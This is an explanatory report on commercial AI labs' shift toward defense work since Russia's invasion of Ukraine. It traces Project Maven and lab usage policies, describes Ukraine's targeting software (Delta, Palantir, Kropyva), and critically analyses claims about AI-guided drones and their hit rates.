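# The war in Ukraine and the turn of commercial AI labs to defense work

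## Where did AI companies stand on military work before the war?

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Both armies have since come to rely on cheap drones and on software that finds targets in drone and satellite images. Some of that software uses artificial intelligence (AI). Over roughly the same years, several American companies went from barring or avoiding military work to selling to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025). These companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, still had a written ban on military use at the start of 2024. By March 2026 it had a Pentagon contract, and its rival Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over two limits on how the military could use its models.

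When the invasion of Ukraine began, AI companies had ruled out less military work than most retellings suggest. Those limits are the baseline for testing whether the war caused the companies' turn to defense work, as people often conclude. Sheera Frenkel, a technology reporter at The New York Times, put Ukraine first among the reasons for the change in an interview for KQED's *‘We Have To, and Are Proud To’*.

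### The revolt over Project Maven

The best-known refusal came from Google and concerned Project Maven, a military program to analyze video. By 2017 American drones were recording far more footage than analysts could review. That April, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), a memo arguing that the military had to adopt AI much faster. According to Air University, the Air Force's education center, Maven's first task was to apply computer vision, software that picks out objects in images, to drone video.

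Maven's early software was crude. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, a San Francisco startup won Work over by demonstrating a model, trained for $120,000, that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Maven sent its first algorithms to Somalia by the end of 2017, but special operations troops there found them useless and disconnected them. The software later spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, though more than half of its detections were still wrong.

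Google had won its part of the work in September 2017, under an 18-month contract that ran through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. Executives told staff the deal was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. The contract was also part of a wider push into government cloud computing, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018).

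Gizmodo and The Intercept exposed the deal in March 2018. A staff letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it, and the count later passed 4,000. The signers wanted Google to leave Maven and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology." They also addressed the objection that another company would do the work. Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement made the project no less risky for Google, they wrote, because Google's reach into billions of people's lives set it apart (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed their own letter.

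On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven," according to Alba's *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*. Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

Google published its AI Principles the same month, promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people." It also ruled out surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms." The words "principal" and "directly" leave a good deal of room for interpretation. The weapons clause may not have excluded Maven, since its software labeled objects in video and others decided whether to strike. Google also said it would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment,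 veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Maven continued without Google. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a Google vice president, explained that an unnamed company would take over and run some of the work on ordinary Google Cloud servers. Kraus writes that Google's algorithms also stayed in use until early 2020, when Apple bought the firm maintaining them and ended the firm's Maven work. According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft received about $30 million in related contracts starting in 2019, and Amazon about $20 million starting in 2020. The Next Web (2019) relayed a report that the data-analysis company Palantir had also joined Maven. Palantir's display software grew into the Maven Smart System, which the US Army later used to help Ukraine find targets.

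The protest changed one company's conduct and delayed the program somewhat. One member of the Maven team thought the delay led to deaths, arguing that better AI on drone cameras would have saved the ten civilians whom a US drone strike killed in Kabul in 2021. Nobody can check that claim, and the error rates of Maven's early software make it hard to be as certain as he was.

### Three kinds of company

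At least three kinds of business were involved in the events of 2018, though retellings tend to treat "Silicon Valley" as one actor. Only one kind had a substantial ban on military work to lift.

Defense technology companies openly build weapons or military software. Palantir, founded in 2003, received about $2 million early on from In-Q-Tel, the US intelligence agencies' investment arm, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army to make it consider commercial software, and won. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, started in 2017. These firms were unfashionable. San Jose Inside's *The Militarization of Silicon Valley*, a reprint of a New York Times article by Frenkel, quotes the head of Regent, which builds electric seagliders, recalling "a real stigma against defense tech" at the startup incubator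 Y Combinator in 2021.

Cloud and satellite providers sell computing, storage, images and communications to nearly anyone, armies included. They include Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's cloud division, the satellite companies Maxar and Planet, and SpaceX's Starlink internet service. Most of them had never left the defense market. Microsoft booked roughly $1.5 billion in defense contracts in fiscal 2020, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, Amazon to Split Contract as $10 Billion Deal Canceled*, and in March 2021 the Army offered it a deal worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. Google returned to the big cloud contracts in December 2022, ten months into the war, when it shared $9 billion of Pentagon work with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* (Copp and O'Brien 2022). The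 war hardly explains that purchase, because in July 2021 the Pentagon had already scrapped JEDI, an earlier cloud contract, and signaled that it would split the work among suppliers (Nix and Capaccio 2021).

The main American labs training frontier models are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Some labs are also cloud providers or sell through them. Google is both a lab and a cloud provider, and in 2024 TIME described a dispute between its AI division, which had pledged never to work on military technology, and its cloud business, which was selling that division's AI to militaries (quoted in Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*). Microsoft resells OpenAI's models. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon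 was trying those models through Microsoft in 2023, when OpenAI's rules still prohibited military use.

### Which labs had a ban in February 2022?

Google did, in the limited form of its 2018 pledge. For every other frontier lab the answer is either no or unclear.

OpenAI's position when Russia invaded is unclear. It had been selling access to its models since June 2020, and the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that "Usage guidelines" with a list of disallowed uses were in force at the time. The changelog does not record whether the list mentioned the military. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published a week into the war, discusses propaganda, malware and spam but does not mention the military. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI had no ban on military use, since the essay was not a list of rules. A ban was in place by May 2023,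 when The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reported that OpenAI would not discuss whether it applied to a Pentagon intelligence agency. The policy listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" under "activity that has high risk of physical harm."

Anthropic, founded in 2021, had no public product when the war began, so it had no customers to whom a usage policy could apply. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces passages from its later rules that forbade customers to design or market weapons and did not mention armed forces. Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023, and xAI and the French lab Mistral were founded the same year.

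Meta wrote its Llama rules after the war had begun, and OpenAI may have written its explicit ban then too. Frenkel gave the usual account to KQED, saying that Google, Meta and OpenAI all rewrote their terms after the 2018 protests to keep their AI out of defense. That account doesn't fit OpenAI or Meta, because neither had a comparable model on offer in 2018.

A usage policy is also weaker than it sounds. It sets the terms for ordinary customers, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that a developer may negotiate a custom contract even with a weapons manufacturer.

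### A detector on a drone and a model on a server

In this war, "AI" refers to two very different kinds of software, and whether the labs had any part in the fighting depends on which kind a report is about.

A small vision model takes in a frame of video and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a score for how likely the label is to be right. Developers train it on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn the boxes. It may have only a few million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so it fits on a cheap chip that draws a few watts. The chip can ride on the drone and process many frames a second without a radio link, an arrangement engineers call edge deployment. Both sides in Ukraine jam radio links, so working without one is most of the appeal. Free detection models are available, and a small team with good footage can adapt one without permission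 from OpenAI or anyone else.

Frontier models, by contrast, are large and run on servers in data centers. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Users reach these models over a network, and an answer can take seconds or minutes, which makes them unsuitable for steering a drone through its last few hundred meters, especially under jamming. They are much better suited to staff work such as translating intercepted messages, summarizing reports, writing code, and drafting a list of possible targets. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) made a similar distinction, noting that ChatGPT could not fly a drone or fire a missile but could help with the related code and procurement orders.

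Labs also train frontier models to refuse some requests. The Intercept (2026) reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused its request for help ranking targets for drone strikes. A truck detector has no such training to refuse, so it labels trucks regardless of who owns them.

A drone that recognizes a tank by itself is no evidence that a frontier lab was involved, and a lab's usage policy could not have stopped it. The boundary between frontier models and drone software is shifting, though, because compact language models now run on laptops and a frontier model can write the code that trains a detector.

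### The kill chain and the human in the loop

Militaries call the steps from finding a target to checking the results of a strike the kill chain. Suppose a Ukrainian unit is hunting supply trucks. A reconnaissance drone films a road, and an analyst or a program notices a truck in the footage. The unit fixes the truck's position and follows it. An officer decides that it is a lawful target worth a munition, an attack drone hits it, and another drone checks the result. Much of the time in this process goes to moving information. A former Senate staffer quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described watching US troops work across a dozen chat windows and copy data by hand from one machine to another. AI can speed up any of the steps, and a company can work on one without working on the others.

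Systems also differ in how much control people keep over the strike. With a human in the loop, software may draw a box around the truck, but the drone doesn't attack until a person confirms the target and orders the strike. With a human on the loop, the drone picks out the truck and begins its dive unprompted while an operator watches and can call it off. With the human out of the loop, the operator sends the drone to a stretch of road, the radio link drops, and the drone selects a truck and hits it with nobody able to intervene.

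US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The drone with the watching operator and the drone with no link both meet that definition, because each selects its own truck. A drone does not meet it if a pilot marks the truck and software then flies the final stretch, a technique called terminal guidance.

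A human in the loop can still provide very little oversight. One American officer, who formally made every decision, told Manson how he quickly agreed to Maven's suggestions: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### Dates to keep in mind

- February 2022: Russia invades. Google's weapons pledge is in force.
- April and May 2022: Russian troops withdraw from around Kyiv, and the war shifts to the east and south. The US Army begins passing Ukraine possible targets that it has found with Maven's help.
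- September to November 2022: Ukraine retakes most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- Summer and fall 2023: A Ukrainian counteroffensive stalls.
- January 10, 2024: OpenAI deletes "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses.
- 2024 and 2025: The war becomes one of attrition, with drones and jamming everywhere along the front.
- November 2024: Meta opens its Llama models to US national security agencies. Anthropic offers its Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon.
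- December 2024: OpenAI and Anduril agree to build anti-drone systems.
- February 2025: Google drops its weapons pledge.
- June and July 2025: The Pentagon awards OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.
- February 2026: OpenAI puts ChatGPT on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon had asked for "all lawful uses," as Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported.
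- February and March 2026: Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapse, and the dispute goes to court. OpenAI announces a new Pentagon contract that it says respects limits on domestic spying and lethal strikes, a claim The Intercept (2026) found impossible to verify.
- 2026: More than 600 Google employees sign a letter against military use of the company's AI while Google negotiates with the Pentagon, TechRadar reports.
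- November 20, 2026: OpenAI's newest usage policy takes effect. It prohibits weapons work and requires OpenAI's approval for national security uses, with case-by-case exceptions for chosen partners.

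## How has software gathered intelligence and chosen targets in Ukraine?

Software in Ukraine has mostly sorted information and sent it quickly to people who could act on it. AI does part of that work, mainly recognizing vehicles in video and transcribing intercepted speech. The programs that draw the maps, pass targets around and aim the artillery are mostly ordinary software. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that in late 2024 AI at the front was still largely experimental and mainly supported people. The use of AI has since spread, though news stories tend to call all of this software "AI."

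This section follows one hypothetical target, a Russian howitzer under some trees 15 kilometers behind the front, through the real programs that would handle it.

### Finding the howitzer

A reconnaissance drone will probably spot a target first, but a satellite might. Early in the invasion, Ukraine used commercial satellite images only occasionally, according to *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) for the French institute Ifri. In August 2022 a Ukrainian charity paid the company ICEYE for access to one of its radar satellites, which can take images through cloud. As companies launched more satellites, the wait between passes over a given place fell from hours in 2022 to minutes by 2025.

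When a user requests an image of an area, Palantir's MetaConstellation works out which satellites, from several companies and governments, can take it. It then sends the request and runs recognition models on the images that come back. Some of those models run on the satellites themselves, so that only the detections a model rates as relevant reach the user, according to *The Datafication of War* (Croft, 2025). That briefing, written for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, relies heavily on Palantir's own product pages. Recognizing a howitzer in a radar image takes AI. Ordinary scheduling software can work out which satellite will pass over a field next, although Palantir also advertises the choice of satellite as AI.

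Ukrainian developers also built AI speech recognition and translation software to follow Russian soldiers' and pilots' conversations over unencrypted radios, as Wagstaff reported in *New Model Army* (2023). The government adapted a tax app so that citizens could send in photos of Russian troops, which doesn't require AI.

Programs such as Griselda, from a Ukrainian start-up that raised $600,000 in early 2025, analyze text. Kostiuk and colleagues write that Griselda processes large amounts of data in seconds and connects to Ukraine's main map and artillery programs. Zvook, a network of microphones used for air defense, uses machine learning to detect the sound of drones and missiles in flight. It would not detect a silent target on the ground, such as a parked howitzer.

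### Putting every sighting on one map

Ukraine brings all these reports together in Delta, a live map that soldiers open on a phone or tablet. Volunteers from a drone group called Aerorozvidka began it in 2016. CSIS dates its first AI features to 2024, when developers began adding software that searches video and text for enemy forces.

The Ministry of Defense formally adopted Delta in 2023. The military had been developing an official rival, Dzvin, but bureaucracy and corruption had ruined it. Delta spread slowly. In 2022 only some brigades used it, and soldiers moved information between apps by sending screenshots. The ministry didn't finish introducing Delta across the defense forces until August 2025. The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, said in May 2026 that Delta joins "every drone, every sensor, every strike platform" in one network, according to The Insider's *General AI*. That is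 probably an overstatement, given how slowly Delta spread.

Several modules accompany the map. Vezha collects live video from drones. Mission Control tracks drone crews' launch sites, routes and tasks so that the crews don't get in each other's way. Target Hub follows each target from discovery onward. There is also a messenger, a file store and an internal market where units trade electronic points for drones and jamming equipment.

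Much of intelligence fusion (combining data from many sources into one picture) is bookkeeping that doesn't require AI. If a drone crew and an intercepted call both place a gun in the same tree line, both reports appear at the same coordinates, and a person can see that they probably concern the same howitzer. But bookkeeping isn't enough when Ukraine takes in tens of terabytes of video, satellite images, sound and text every day, far more than its analysts could look through.

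### Recognizing it

The ministry's recognition models, called Avengers, run on the video that reaches Delta. They mark objects in the image with a box and a label, and can catch something in the trees that a drone pilot missed while looking at the road. AI matters most at this step. A Ukrainian news report from October 2025, which Kostiuk and colleagues cite, put the time to detect a piece of equipment at two seconds.

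The ministry, which runs the software, has said that these systems analyze more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The first figure is easy to believe, since it works out to some 3,300 feeds a day and drones watch most of the front.

The 70% is much harder to interpret. "Help identify" could mean that the software noticed a howitzer first, or that it drew a box around one the pilot was already circling. The total is also unclear, because it can't include targets that nobody found. The figure would stay at 70% even if Russian crews hid half their guns from both people and software.

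It also leaves out false alarms. Suppose 100 howitzers pass in front of Ukrainian cameras in a day and the software marks 70 of them. The ministry could report "70% of targets" no matter how many other objects the software marks by mistake. If it also marks 30 tractors and fallen trees, seven in ten alerts are real. If it marks 700, only one in eleven is real, and the officer reviewing the alerts will soon stop checking them.

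### Assigning, approving and firing

Once the howitzer is on the map, Target Hub can offer it to a unit within range. If that unit has artillery, it will almost certainly use Kropyva, a program the volunteer group Army SOS wrote in 2014. A soldier enters the howitzer's coordinates on a tablet, and the program sends the coordinates and the aiming solution to the nearest available battery.

Kropyva is a map and ballistics calculator, and no account of how it works describes any AI. Its makers have kept it up to date, and updates can correct for differences between the propellant charges of the shells Ukraine fires, which come from many countries. By CSIS's figures, 90 to 95% of Ukrainian artillery units have adopted it. It often cuts the time between order and strike by up to a factor of ten. Armor, a similar tool for tank units and indirect fire, is meant to cut coordination time from 25 minutes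 or more to between five and seven.

Speed is the usual argument for using AI in targeting. Kostiuk and colleagues credit AI filters, including Delta's and Palantir's, with shortening decisions from days to minutes, and they credit satellite internet with cutting the time from sighting to shot to under five minutes. These gains overlap. When a battery fires four minutes after a sighting, a Starlink dish and a calculator both contribute to that speed, but all of it is usually credited to AI in headlines about the technology.

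An officer still has to approve a strike. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that people keep control of lethal decisions, and CSIS found no fully autonomous use of AI on the battlefield as of 2024, although some drones can now finish an attack alone after losing their radio link. But the officer often reviews a processed target instead of the raw footage and, without opening the video, can approve a strike on a tractor that the software has labeled as a howitzer.

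After the strike, a drone films the result. Analysts can use Vezha to tag the footage, reconstruct the sequence of events and record whether the howitzer is out of action. The results go to dashboards that show commanders how much ammunition each unit used and how quickly it responded. This is mostly record-keeping, but the footage is also used to train new models.

### PRISMA and strikes deep inside Russia

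Palantir's role is easiest to see in Ukraine's long-range drone attacks, far from the front. On May 31, 2026, CNN broadcast a report from a unit that plans these attacks for HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency. The unit's operators were using a Palantir program called PRISMA, according to Khomenko's article *Inside Ukraine’s Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia* in the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media.

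PRISMA uses data on where Russia has intercepted drones, which areas its radars cover, the activity of its air defenses and the routes that earlier waves flew. It looks for gaps in these defenses and calculates new routes, and operators can change flight plans during a raid. For example, if Russian crews shot down ten drones near one town last night, PRISMA can route tonight's wave around it.

In these raids, people pick the refinery, and the software mainly helps by choosing the route. Unlike the howitzer, a refinery stays in one place and anyone can look up where it is, so the hard part is getting there.

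Accounts of the broadcast differ on scale. RBC-Ukraine wrote that Palantir's AI controls thousands of drones simultaneously. Khomenko wrote only of "large numbers" of drones, and The Insider wrote that PRISMA can process thousands of routes at once. The Insider's version is much more likely, because computers routinely compare thousands of possible routes, while steering thousands of drones in flight would be extraordinary. All three articles rely on a single visit by a television crew, which saw what HUR chose to show it, so they don't independently confirm one another.

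The evidence that Ukraine uses Gotham, Palantir's main product for armies and spy agencies, is weaker. Gotham gathers satellite images, sensor readings, intelligence reports and other records, and links those about the same person, object or event. Palantir markets it for the whole kill chain, including matching a target to a weapon. One of its demonstration videos briefly shows a battlefield in Ukraine, but that could just be an illustration. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defense minister until the summer of 2026, has said that Ukrainian forces use Palantir's systems to analyze and plan long-range strikes, but he has never directly said that they use Gotham. A pro-war Russian Telegram channel with no inside knowledge suggested that PRISMA is a layer on top of Gotham, which is plausible.

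### Maven's help from Germany

Since the spring of 2022, US Army staff in Germany have also looked for targets on Ukraine's behalf, using Maven to search American intelligence for Russian positions and passing the locations to Ukraine. In the howitzer's case, an American satellite might photograph the tree line and a Maven model might flag the gun. Maven is used only to find and recognize the target, and Ukrainian officers decide whether to fire at it.

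Maven has changed a great deal since 2022, so descriptions of the current version may not apply to that year. Croft writes that the Maven Smart System now connects to a large language model that helps select targets and plan attacks. That connection runs through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, whose military version the company demonstrated publicly in April 2023. The language model was therefore very unlikely to have been part of the help Ukraine received in the first year of the war. That help did include Maven's image recognition. Maven's early models had got more than half their detections wrong, which is a good reason for people to check detections before passing them on.

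### How much of the targeting does Palantir do?

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told TIME magazine that his company's software is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine" (Bergengruen, 2024, *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*). In a version that Croft quotes, he added that no more than two or three minutes pass between the algorithms starting to look for a target and the strike. Many articles have since repeated the claim, some without mentioning that it comes from Karp, whose company sells the software.

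Karp has a commercial incentive to make Palantir's role sound large. Palantir gave Ukraine its software for free, and Bergengruen reports that it did so to show what the product could do.

Karp has more recently given the Ukrainians more of the credit. In May 2026 he claimed a "very large role in a lot of the targeting acquisition," but said of the whole targeting system that "a large part was built by" the Ukrainians. *Easy-to-Use, Interactive, Adaptive* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports both remarks, which he made in an interview with UNITED24 Media. The same month he told the German newspaper Die Welt that Ukraine's forces, down to individual units, use Palantir "like an operating system for war." He added that the Ukrainians write and control almost all the code for air defense and targeting, and that Palantir has no access to it. *Palantir's laboratory* (Events in Ukraine, 2026), from a newsletter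 hostile to Palantir and the Ukrainian government, quotes Karp's words from the Die Welt interview.

Karp also attacked Berlin in that interview for refusing to buy from Palantir, and his statements about the software suit a sales pitch. Calling it an operating system makes it sound indispensable, and Events in Ukraine suspects him of exaggerating for that reason. Denying any access to the code reassures buyers who worry about control of their data. But the denial also weakens his estimates, because a company that can't see what its customer is doing can't easily know how much of the targeting its software handles.

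Ukrainian officials give a narrower and more useful account. In May 2026 Fedorov listed what Ukraine had built with Palantir since 2022: a system for analyzing Russian air attacks in detail, AI for processing large volumes of intelligence, technology for planning deep strikes, and a platform where companies train models on battlefield data. The list is substantial, but he did not mention the drone crews and gun batteries that do most of the shooting along the front. Fedorov was one of Palantir's strongest supporters in Kyiv, so he had no obvious reason to leave out something bigger.

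Independent reporting supports part of the story. Bergengruen visited Palantir's team in Kyiv in October 2023, and an engineer showed her how the software draws on drones, satellites, radar, thermal images and reports from people on the ground. Its models then suggest which enemy positions to hit and how. She also found that Ukraine had trained officials to use MetaConstellation. An office demonstration can show that the software works, but not how many strikes depend on it. The Kyiv team had fewer than a dozen employees, which fits Karp's later admission that Ukrainians did much of the building.

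The newsletter Events in Ukraine argues that Ukraine uses Palantir for higher-level planning and Delta to direct the fighting at the front. Despite its slant, this is probably close to right. It matches Fedorov's list and CSIS's finding that nearly all artillery units aim with Kropyva.

Karp's claim that Palantir does most of the targeting and the claim that Avengers helps identify 70% of targets may well include some of the same targets. "Targeting" can mean spotting a gun, deciding to hit it or planning the route to it, and one gun can go through several programs. Karp could also count a location that Maven found and the US Army passed on as a Palantir success, even if no Ukrainian ever opened a Palantir program. The two claims come from different years, too. Karp was already saying "most" in 2023, before Delta had any AI, and his claim may have been nearer the truth then than it is now.

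Some skeptics doubt that the software matters much. "The tech bros aren't helping us too much," Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told a defense conference. Others pointed to the stalemate of 2023, when both armies were still shelling each other. The skeptics have a point about the course of the war, but the stalemate doesn't show that the software fails to find howitzers, because an army can know where every enemy gun is and still lack the shells to hit them.

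### Mistakes and civilian harm

Outsiders can say little about how often these systems contribute to a mistaken strike. The ministry's headline figures count only what the software found. To connect a civilian death to a recognition error, an investigator would need to know what the model flagged, what the officer saw on the screen, what other intelligence supported the strike and how long the officer took to decide. The wreckage doesn't reveal any of that, so a lack of proven cases would be poor evidence that the software is safe.

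Ukraine may already have much of the information needed to calculate a false-alarm rate or count strikes on misidentified targets. Vezha can reconstruct the timeline of a strike, and Delta's dashboards record the outcome. If the ministry published either statistic, the public would learn far more than it does from the 70% figure. Russia would learn from it too, which is a real reason for secrecy during a war. According to CSIS, Ukraine's digital ministry has said that it doesn't intend to propose rules for AI in defense, so regulation is unlikely to force publication.

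### What Russia has

Russia's targeting software is harder to describe, and much of the public information about it comes from Russia's enemies. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian forces are adding automatic guidance to weapons such as the Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives at it. This puts AI in the weapon itself, at the last step of the targeting process, and doesn't show whether Russia has a system like Delta to support it. Russia has also allegedly used commercial satellite images to choose targets in Ukraine.

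Russian forces have also relied on some of the same equipment. Starlink components have turned up on Russian Molniya drones, and in February 2026 Starlink cut off its Russian users, Events in Ukraine notes. The cutoff must have hurt Russian forces if fast connections speed up their strikes as much as they do Ukraine's.

Russia also adapts to new Ukrainian methods much faster than it used to. Executives in Ukraine's defense industry told CSIS that Russian forces once needed a month or more to find a countermeasure to an innovation. By late 2024, they sometimes needed only two or three days.

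## How do AI-guided drones work, and how much do they improve results?

Small drones that crash into their targets do much of the killing at the front. A pilot steers one by watching live video from its nose camera, so soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones of all kinds caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and 70 to 80% by 2025. Most attacks still fail. Front-line operators interviewed for CSIS's March 2025 study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, said cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time. Very skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50%. Developers hope to raise those rates with software that takes over part of the pilot's job.

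### Why jamming made onboard software valuable

An FPV drone usually sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. Electronic warfare, which jams or deceives radio links and satellite navigation, can disrupt that connection. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by broadcasting powerful noise on the drone's frequencies. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 meters, so a pilot can fly undisturbed for several kilometers and lose control of the drone just short of the target. At 100 kilometers an hour, the last 300 meters take about 11 seconds, which is enough time for a truck to turn off the road.

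These jammers spread quickly once they became small. Kostiuk and colleagues write that the jammers shrank during 2023 from systems that filled multi-ton trucks to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms.

The link also fails without enemy interference. A drone that descends behind a hill can lose radio contact, and Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can deliver the video two to three seconds late, according to CSIS. A truck moving at 50 kilometers an hour travels 28 to 42 meters in that time, so the pilot sees it that far behind its actual position.

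Onboard software avoids all these problems. If the pilot can mark the truck from a kilometer away, the drone no longer needs the pilot by the time it enters the jammer's 300-meter zone.

Jamming also makes weapons that steer by satellite much less accurate. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the accuracy of Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, fell from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a belt of electronic warfare about 60 kilometers wide along the Russian border, so they need another way to determine their position.

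### Finding, steering and navigating

"AI drone" can refer to three different abilities, and many drones have only one of them.

Automatic target recognition labels objects in the camera image, as the Avengers models do for video that reaches Delta. CSIS reports that drones now recognize targets from about a kilometer away in combat, up from 300 meters, and from up to two kilometers in ideal conditions. Inflatable tanks and new camouflage can still fool the models, so developers keep retraining them on new footage. According to the New York Times' *Enter the killer robots*, in the spring of 2026 AI helped most with recognition, for instance by pointing out a camouflaged tank in a forest to the pilot.

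Drone software can identify an object without determining whether attacking it is lawful. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a module that can identify tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers use civilian vehicles, so there is a military reason to include them. If the software identifies a minivan, someone still has to work out who is inside.

Terminal guidance flies the drone during the last part of an attack. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its version to CSIS. When the pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch, a red square appeared around it. One algorithm then followed the truck in the image while another flew the drone. If a target drifts left in the image, the drone turns left, and it keeps correcting until it hits.

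Much of this guidance is barely AI. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that basic systems follow a patch of contrast in the image, which requires no training data. More advanced ones use machine learning to recognize the target, so they can keep tracking a truck that passes behind a tree. The simpler technique often works better for the final dive because it is faster and runs on cheaper hardware. VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems in Ukraine, relies mainly on fixed rules.

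Some drones navigate by terrain images instead of GPS. The drone carries satellite pictures of its route, and software matches the camera's view against them to calculate its position. The Insider notes that these drones are nicknamed "Martians" because NASA's Ingenuity helicopter also navigated on Mars using images of the ground.

Long-range drones benefit most from autonomous navigation because their routes often contain more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defenses. A drone that navigates by itself for hundreds of kilometers can still need a pilot to reach its target. The Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80% of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew parts of its route by itself, but an operator mostly steered the final approach by hand.

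A drone can pick a target only if its recognition software is allowed to pass one to its guidance software with no pilot in between. Terrain matching and terminal guidance can't pick targets themselves. Once a drone has both recognition and guidance software, connecting them may be a fairly small change.

### How much do hit rates improve?

CSIS found that autonomous navigation, in which it includes terminal guidance, raises the share of drone attacks that hit their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. One or two drones can then achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. These figures come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

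The two claims can be checked against each other. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a crew needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit. The chance that at least one of two drones hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)², provided that one drone's failure doesn't affect the other's chance of hitting.

| Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Chance of a hit with two drones | Drones needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
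| 10% | 10 | 19% | 22 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 28% | 15 |
| 20% | 5 | 36% | 11 |
| 40% (a skilled pilot) | 2.5 | 64% | 5 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 91% | 2 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 94% | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 96% | 2 |

The claim about eight or nine drones roughly fits the hit rates if the old rate was about 12%. The last column probably matters more to a commander than the average, because a crew that had to set aside 15 drones to be fairly sure of destroying a howitzer could set aside two.

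Drones don't fail independently, so the table overstates the software's benefit in one respect. Suppose the guidance works on three targets out of four and always fails on the fourth because a net over that target interferes with it. The hit rate with one drone is 75%, and sending a second leaves the chance of a hit at 75% instead of raising it to 94%.

CSIS also describes the gain as "three to four times," but its own rates give a range from 3.5 times (20% to 70%) to eight times (10% to 80%), and the midpoints give five. "Three to four" is right only if the old rate was near 20%. The best pilots already hit 30 to 50% of the time, so their gain would be smaller, between 1.4 and 2.7 times.

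Automatic hits may also do less damage than manual ones. Ukrainian operators expect these systems to strike within a "reasonable radius," so the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily where the armor is thin. An expert flying by hand can aim for the weak spot. If half of manual hits destroyed the tank but only 30% of automatic ones did, the fivefold rise in the hit rate, from 15% to 75%, would only triple the share of drones that destroy a tank, from 7.5% to 22.5%. The 50% and 30% kill rates are hypothetical, and CSIS gives no real ones.

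The larger problem is that nobody in the study ran a trial, which would have sent drones with and without the software against similar targets, on similar days, with similar pilots. The interviewees, some of whom sell the software, may instead have been comparing a good unit's new drones with an average unit's old ones. CSIS writes that people from several military organizations and companies agreed on the figures, which is reassuring, though they could all have been repeating the same number they had heard. The figures are also nearly two years old, so Russia has had plenty of time to respond.

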